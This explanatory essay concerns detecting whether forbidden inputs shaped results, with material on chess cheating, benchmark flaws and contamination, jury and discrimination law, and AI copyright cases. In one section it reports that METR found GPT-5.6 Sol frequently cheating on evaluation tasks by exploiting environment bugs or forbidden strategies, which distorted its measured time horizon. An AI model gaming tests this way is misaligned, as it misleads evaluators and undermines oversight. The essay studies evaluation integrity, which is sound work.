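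David Smerdon, a grandmaster and behavioural economist quoted by Doggers in *Chess.com*, thought the report moved people's estimates of the probability of in-person cheating towards 50%, whether they had started at 10–20% or above 80%. A single likelihood ratio multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it can't raise the low estimates and lower the high ones. The two groups could have converged only if they read the evidence differently. For example, those who had trusted Niemann may have been struck by the amount of online cheating, and those who hadn't by the lack of evidence from in-person games.

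### Why a few hints are hard to detect

Carlsen's defence argued that Regan's negative result meant little. It cited Regan's own rough estimate that the test had a fair chance of catching a player only after he had received help on three moves a game over six to nine rounds.

In the invented tournament, the player would match the engine 200 times with help on every move, and z would be almost 15. If she instead got one hint in each of the nine games, always in a position where she had a 30% chance of finding the move herself, each hint would add 0.7 of a match on average. All nine would add 6.3 matches and raise z by only about 1. Three hints a game would raise it by about 3. Occasional hints raise z much less than constant help because the test adds up evidence over all her moves, and most of them are still her own.

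A hint can greatly affect the result of a game while barely changing the record of moves. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured this in games between two copies of an engine that he had weakened to amateur level. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, one well-chosen hint raised the recipient's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Humans are worse at turning an advantage into a win, so Keren gives a more cautious estimate of 0.63 for a human player who receives one hint. Grandmasters may benefit more or less.

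Turk and Polson try to use information that Regan's total discards. If two players face the same positions and match the engine equally often, they get the same z, even if one was accurate mainly in the easy positions and the other mainly in the hard ones. Honest players tend to make more mistakes as positions get harder. They therefore test for games in which accuracy rises after the position becomes difficult.

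It also lets a reviewer check after every game. The evidence total starts at 1, and each game multiplies it by a factor that averages no more than 1 for an honest player. An honest player's total then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of how the player performs when she is honest, and that estimate may be out of date if she has improved.

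Turk and Polson tested the method on simulated 40-game matches with 40 moves analysed per game. It had almost no power when the player got help on five or fewer moves a game. Power was 15% with eight assisted moves and 79% with twelve. These figures may be optimistic for real chess, since the simulated cheats differed from honest players in exactly the way the test is designed to detect.

When simulated players got a little help on every move, an older kind of test, based on overall accuracy and matches, separated them perfectly from honest players, while the new test had an AUC of only 0.59. Turk and Polson recommend combining the two and warn against treating a negative result as evidence of innocence.

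An unlikely-looking run of results can also lead to a false accusation. In 2023 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points from 46 fast online games, and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, publicly suggested that this was too improbable to have been achieved honestly. As Turk and Polson recount, Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

Such a streak can arise by chance. Suppose a player wins 90% of his games against much weaker opponents, draws 5% and loses 5%. If the games are independent, he will score at least 45.5 in about 2.8% of sets of 46. Over 4,600 games, or 100 such sets, he should do it almost three times on average.

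In 2026, FIDE's ethics commission found Kramnik responsible in a case about his public statements on other players, including David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky. The charges in the written decision include false or unjustified accusations (FIDE, 2026).

### A benchmark with two faults

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from 12 public Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes its own fix, which passes or fails a set of hidden tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A reader of the scores might have concluded that the remaining problems were too hard for the models.

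*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a function name not given in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

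That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would have scored at most 83.6%, so the best model was close to the limit. The true limit may be lower, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, though those probably contain a smaller share of flaws because o3 had solved them reliably.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. A programmer would be unlikely to choose that name independently, so it works much like a planted marker. The model's chain of thought showed the name's probable source. It included the fact that the project had added the parameter in about version 4.1, which is in the project's public release notes. The model could have learned this without seeing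 the benchmark.

To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the problem description, the tests and the original human fix, and it could change its approach after each reply. Another model rated how much specific new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much to the model it was questioning.

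All three models reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of a repair. When OpenAI used the same procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and weaker cases, and no model produced a complete repair verbatim. This difference makes it less likely that the questioning itself produced the matches.

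The procedure shows exposure but not the size of its effect. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't say by how much. The flawed tests lower a model's score and the exposure raises it, so 80.9% could overstate or understate the model's skill. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

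### Answers found during a search

A system that searches the web during a test can leave a log of everything it read, so exposure during a test is easier to document than exposure during training. Wang and colleagues sort what the system may find into three levels. In the mildest, the search results include addresses that name the benchmark or identify the question. In the second, the system finds leaked material that narrows down where to look. In the most serious, it finds the answer itself and only has to copy it. A single attempt can involve all three.

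A reviewer can't tell from the final answer whether the system saw a published answer or only an address containing the benchmark's name, and the two call for different corrections. The address may have had no effect, while a published answer can let the system skip the whole task. Even then, as the medical benchmarks showed, the system may have been able to answer correctly without seeing the published answer.

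Logs can also weaken a suspicion that forbidden inputs were used. *Agent2World* (2025) presents a system that writes programs simulating an environment, with help from a component that searches the web. To check whether this component had been finding benchmark solutions, the developers compared the text it had retrieved for each task with the correct program, looking for any shared run of ten tokens. They found none in 32 tasks from one benchmark and 18 from another.

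The result makes frequent copying unlikely. If the 50 tasks are typical, a leak rate above about 6% would have produced at least one match 95% of the time. But the search could have missed a copied solution with different variable names or spacing, and it does not show what was in the underlying model's training data.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced a harder version of the problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). It was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Length here is the time the task would take a person, not the time the model spends working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

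In many runs the model appeared to succeed but had cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
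|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person twenty hours. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR drops those runs and 80% if they count as successes. The time horizon is below twenty hours in the first case and above it in the other two. The exact estimate in those two cases depends on the few longer tasks available. After METR's January 2026 update, only 31 of the 228 tasks in its collection took people eight hours or more. Dropping the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

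Each rule also depends on a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, as Anthropic assumed for three BrowseComp answers. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved every one. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly when it was stuck.

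According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures. On that basis, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and behind Claude Mythos. But the 11.3-hour estimate may be too high, because METR would have counted any cheating run it missed as an honest success.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

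## How courts decide from outcomes

Investigators can sometimes read a system's logs or question a player after a suspicious result. A court reviewing a jury's verdict usually can't examine how the jury reached it, because the law keeps the jury's discussions closed. US courts have therefore had to decide how much they may infer from outcomes and who must explain a suspicious outcome.

### Why jurors can't explain their verdict

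Jurors know better than anyone whether forbidden information affected their verdict, but Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely prevents them from testifying about it when someone challenges the verdict. The rule bars testimony about anything said or done during deliberations, the effect of anything on a juror's vote, and jurors' mental processes. Jurors may still testify about outside information that improperly reached the jury, outside influence on a juror, and mistakes on the verdict form.

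Suppose a juror brings in a newspaper that describes the defendant's earlier convictions. Another juror may testify that the newspaper was in the room, but not that it changed her vote, so the judge has to assess its influence some other way. A confession that jurors heard in court before the judge excluded it ordinarily doesn't count as outside information, so they can't testify that they relied on it. Experiments with mock juries nevertheless suggest that such evidence often has an effect.

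The U.S. Supreme Court's *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017) traces the rule to a 1785 English case in which Lord Mansfield refused to hear jurors' evidence that they had decided by a game of chance. Some American states later let jurors describe events in the jury room, which other jurors could confirm, but not their own thoughts. Congress considered this version but chose the stricter one in 1975. Supporters of the stricter rule argued that jurors speak more freely if nobody can later make them repeat what they said. The rule also protects jurors from harassment by the losing side and makes verdicts more final.

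The rule that provides these benefits can also exclude evidence of juror misconduct. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of testimony that jurors had used alcohol and drugs during a trial. In *Warger v. Shauers* (2014), the Court applied the rule even to a claim that a juror had been dishonest during jury selection.

*Peña-Rodriguez* created an exception for racial bias. After a Colorado jury convicted Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez of unlawful sexual contact and harassment, two jurors told his lawyer that a third had made remarks including "I think he did it because he's Mexican". The Colorado courts refused to consider their statements, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that the constitutional right to an impartial jury required courts to consider such evidence. The majority reasoned that racial bias is a recurring threat to the whole justice system, and that jurors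 may be reluctant to report it before the verdict because that means calling a fellow juror a bigot.

The exception applies only when a juror made a statement showing overt racial bias, and the statement must tend to show that the bias was a significant reason for that juror's vote to convict. It does not help when a juror reasons in the same way but says nothing, because there is no statement to report. The Court did not decide how strong the evidence must be to justify a new trial.

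### A pattern in 870 summonses

Someone who can't question the decision-makers may still be able to find a pattern in their decisions. A jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, convicted Rodrigo Partida of burglary with intent to rape. He argued that the county discriminated against Mexican Americans when choosing grand juries, which decide whether to bring charges. Commissioners appointed by a judge picked the people to summon. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over eleven years, or 39%.

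In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared these figures with a random draw from the population:

expected number = 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688, and

standard deviation = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

The shortfall of 349 people is about 29 standard deviations. The Court noted that a social scientist would doubt that a draw was random once the gap exceeded two or three standard deviations. It put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

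That figure rules out a lottery, but the commissioners weren't supposed to hold one. Texas required grand jurors to be literate citizens of good character with no serious criminal record, so the right comparison is with an unbiased choice among qualified people. At the Supreme Court hearing, the state's lawyer suggested that differences in education explained the gap. The Court calculated that Mexican Americans made up 65% of residents aged 25 or over with any schooling. An unbiased choice from that group would be expected to include about 566 Mexican Americans, and the gap is still about 16 standard deviations. By the same formula, the result would fall within two standard deviations only if Mexican Americans made up no more than about 42% of the qualified population.

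The Court ruled that the original disparity, together with a selection method that left plenty of room for discrimination, obliged Texas to provide an explanation. It did not rely on the 65% figure, because no trial court had tested the assumptions behind it. Texas had called the judge who appointed the commissioners to testify, but not the commissioners themselves, who were the only people able to explain their choices, so Partida won. The Court also refused to assume that Mexican American officials would never discriminate against other Mexican Americans.

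Partida didn't have to show that a different grand jury would have declined to charge him. The rule forbade discrimination in choosing grand jurors, so the relevant outputs were the 870 summonses. His own grand jury came from a list of 20 people, 10 of whom had Spanish surnames. A random draw from the county would produce 10 or fewer such names about once in 270 lists. That is suspicious, but it is far weaker evidence than the eleven-year record. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit likewise refused to look at one year's figures in isolation, finding the sample too small to support even a marginal inference of discrimination.

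### A pattern in death sentences

Ten years after *Castaneda*, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case about sentencing. Warren McCleskey, a black man, had received a death sentence in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery. He relied on a study by David Baldus and two colleagues of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) gives these figures from it:

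| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought the death penalty | Defendant received it |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

Some of these differences could reflect how serious the crimes were, so Baldus also used a model that adjusted for 39 nonracial factors. In that model, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing black people. The defendant's own race made much less difference.

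The effect was strongest in cases of middling seriousness, where juries had a real choice. Baldus placed McCleskey's case in this group. Among such cases, 34.4% of those with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with black victims. If the two sets of cases were alike in every other way, the formula for the probability of necessity gives a lower bound of

(34.4 − 14.4) / 34.4 ≈ 58%.

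At least 58% of the people sentenced to death in the white-victim cases would then have avoided that sentence if their victims had been black. Justice William Brennan made almost the same calculation in his dissent, using rounded figures. He concluded that the jury would more likely than not have spared McCleskey if the officer had been black.

The Court rejected McCleskey's claim by five votes to four. The majority assumed the study was statistically valid, but said it could show only a risk that race had affected some sentences, and a smaller risk that it had affected any particular sentence. McCleskey's own expert had testified that statistics could not determine whether the victim's race explained the sentence in a given case.

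To show that Georgia had denied him equal protection of the laws, McCleskey had to prove that decision-makers in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. This is harder to prove than influence, since a victim's race could affect jurors who didn't intend it to. The majority also distinguished his evidence from Partida's. A jury commission or an employer makes many decisions under fairly uniform criteria, so an unexplained pattern may reveal its policy. The Baldus study combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each of which could consider almost anything about the defendant and the crime.

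The majority added that Georgia had no practical way to rebut the study, because jurors can't testify about their motives and prosecutors shouldn't have to defend old decisions. It considered discretion essential to criminal justice, so it wanted "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused that discretion. It also feared that accepting the claim would lead defendants to challenge other punishments by citing other statistical differences, perhaps even ones related to facial features.

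Brennan answered that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment required a different test. He argued that under the Court's earlier decisions, a defendant had to show only that the sentencing system created a substantial risk of an arbitrary death sentence, not that his own sentence was arbitrary. Those decisions had relied on speculation about how a system might work, whereas McCleskey had data on how Georgia's worked. Brennan also thought the statistics were more credible because Georgia once had separate criminal laws for black and white people. Because a jury must acquit a defendant who is only probably guilty, he saw no justification for executing someone when race had probably determined the sentence.

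The majority was right that the study couldn't identify which sentences race had changed. But the 58% figure doesn't require identifying them, and the two sides disagreed mainly about whether such a probability could be enough. The figure is open to challenge because it depends on Baldus having measured the important differences between cases. The trial judge had found gaps in his data, such as missing information about plea bargains and the credibility of witnesses.

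One of the trial judge's criticisms was mistaken, however. Baldus's largest model accounted for just under half of the statistical variation in sentences, and the judge took this to mean that it failed to predict half of the cases. But the share of variation a model accounts for is different from the share of cases it predicts correctly. Since most of the defendants avoided a death sentence, even a model that never predicted one would have been right most of the time.

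*Castaneda* and *McCleskey* also treat missing explanations differently. Texas lost partly because it didn't call the commissioners to testify. In McCleskey's case nobody could call the jurors, and the majority counted that against him. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, later named *McCleskey* as the case in which he most wished he had voted differently, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*.

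### Making the other side explain

In some cases a court can require the person who made a decision to explain it. American lawyers may use *peremptory challenges* to remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In the trial that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the prosecutor used his challenges to remove all four black people in the jury pool.

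An earlier decision required a defendant to show how prosecutors had behaved in other cases. *Batson* let him rely on evidence from his own trial and set out three steps. First, the defendant presents facts that suggest the prosecutor removed jurors because of their race. The prosecutor then has to give a reason unrelated to race, and simply asserting good faith is not enough. Finally, the judge decides whether the defendant has proved deliberate discrimination. vLex's *Batson v. Kentucky 476 U.S. 79 (1986)* notes that this last step leaves much to the judge's discretion.

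The first step can show that a pattern of challenges is unlikely to be due to chance. Kentucky's rules imply a list of about 28 potential jurors, and the prosecutor had six challenges. If he had used all six at random, he would have removed all four black jurors less than once in 1,000 times. But lawyers don't choose at random, and the four might have had something other than race in common that worried him. The second step requires him to give his reason, and the judge can then check whether he kept white jurors to whom it also applied.

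A prosecutor can still invent a plausible reason. The Supreme Court case *Foster v. Chatman* (2016) shows how much a reviewer may miss without the prosecution's file. At Timothy Foster's murder trial in Georgia in 1987, prosecutors removed all four remaining black candidates for the jury and gave a list of reasons for each. The Georgia courts accepted those reasons. Years later, Foster's lawyers obtained the file through a public-records request. It contained lists with the black candidates' names highlighted in green. It also had a page headed "definite NO's" that listed six names, starting with the five black candidates who had originally qualified.

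The file also contradicted some of the prosecutor's explanations. He had told the trial court that he decided to remove one black woman, Marilyn Garrett, only at the last minute, but her name was on the "definite NO's" page. He had also said that she was too young, at 34, although he accepted eight white candidates under 36. The trial record alone was enough to compare the ages, but the notes made an innocent explanation much harder to believe. The Supreme Court ruled that race had been a substantial reason for removing Garrett and one other candidate.

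Prison Legal News' *Eleventh Circuit Overturns 1990 Alabama Death Sentence Over Racially Biased Jury Selection* reports that a federal appeals court ruled in favour of a man named Sockwell. The court held that the decisive question is whether the prosecution's race-neutral explanation is believable.

### Proving an independent source

Prosecutors who have forced a witness to testify bear a heavier burden. The US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but the government can compel testimony if it promises not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness in a criminal case. If the government later prosecutes the witness, the testimony is a forbidden input to its case.

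The witness would find it almost impossible to prove that a lead came from his testimony, because only the prosecutors know how they found their evidence. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court therefore required prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from a legitimate source wholly independent of the testimony, rather than just deny having used the testimony.

Prosecutors can seal their evidence before a witness gives compelled testimony, which preserves a record of what they had without it. The prosecutors of Oliver North, a former White House aide, did this before his televised testimony to Congress in 1987. But the sealed files couldn't show whether other witnesses had changed their accounts after hearing him. A federal appeals court set aside North's convictions in 1990 and ordered a much closer examination of what the witnesses had learned from his testimony.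 The case ended the next year after an important witness, Robert McFarlane, said that North's testimony had influenced his own.

If a court can't tell whether a forbidden input had any influence, the person alleging influence usually loses, as McCleskey would. Under the *Kastigar* rule, the same uncertainty about the testimony meant that North won.

### Similarity as proof of copying

Copyright law forbids copying but allows two people to create the same thing independently. A court must therefore decide whether the earlier work influenced the later one, usually without a witness to any copying. In American cases, the claimant can offer circumstantial evidence that the defendant had *access* to the earlier work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear it, and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. The defendant can respond with evidence of *independent creation*,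 such as dated drafts.

In 1984, a federal appeals court in Chicago decided *Selle v. Gibb*, in which Ronald Selle claimed that the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" copied a song of his. Selle had performed his song a few times near Chicago and sent recordings of it to eleven music companies. Nothing connected those performances or recordings to the Bee Gees, who had evidence, including a working tape, that they wrote their song in France.

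Selle relied on similarity instead. His expert compared the opening eight bars and found that 24 notes matched in pitch and position, out of 34 in Selle's passage and 40 in the Bee Gees'. The expert testified that the two songs could not have been written independently. The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed.

The appeals court accepted that *striking similarity* can help to prove access, but only if copying is the only explanation for it, and not coincidence, independent creation or a common source. Selle's expert had not ruled out a common source, and the court wanted evidence that the shared passages were unusually complex or distinctive. In likelihood-ratio terms, 24 matching notes mean little without an estimate of how often two simple popular songs share that many by chance. The court also required some other evidence that the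 Bee Gees could have heard the song.

Planted errors avoid the problem of coincidence, but proving that a source was used doesn't settle whether the use was forbidden. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a telephone company had put fictitious entries in its directory to catch copiers, and four of these entries appeared in a rival's directory. The copying was clear, but the company lost in the Supreme Court because copyright doesn't protect bare facts such as names and telephone numbers.

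### Text reproduced by AI models

The same distinction applies in lawsuits over AI training data. When a model reproduces a long passage from a work, that can be evidence that its developer used the work, but many developers have admitted using the disputed material or had to disclose it during the lawsuit. Courts have therefore often considered reproduced text to decide other questions, such as whether the model contains a copy of the work or whether its outputs harm the market for the original.

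In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. Even prompts designed to extract the books produced no more than about 50 tokens from any of them. A reviewer who saw only the outputs might easily have cleared Meta, but the company's own evidence showed that it had downloaded and used the books. The limited reproduction did help Meta argue fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The judge ruled for Meta on that ground, while stressing that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market.

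In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week, the authors who sued did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. The judge ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. The evidence came from records of how the company had acquired its files, and no answer from Claude could have shown whether a copy was bought or pirated.

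Reproduced text mattered more in a German case. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which represents songwriters, in a suit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court compared its outputs with the texts in the training data. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, and concluded that the models had stored them. It treated this storage as copying under German law.

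The same month, the High Court in London found that Stability AI had infringed Getty Images' trade marks to a limited extent, because some pictures from its image generator contained versions of the watermark Getty puts on its photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim that the training infringed its copyright. It lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and the watermarks couldn't show where it had happened.

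The *New York Times* included 100 examples of reproduced articles in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had used manipulative prompts to get them, which leaves open how often ordinary users receive such text. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to help answer that question.
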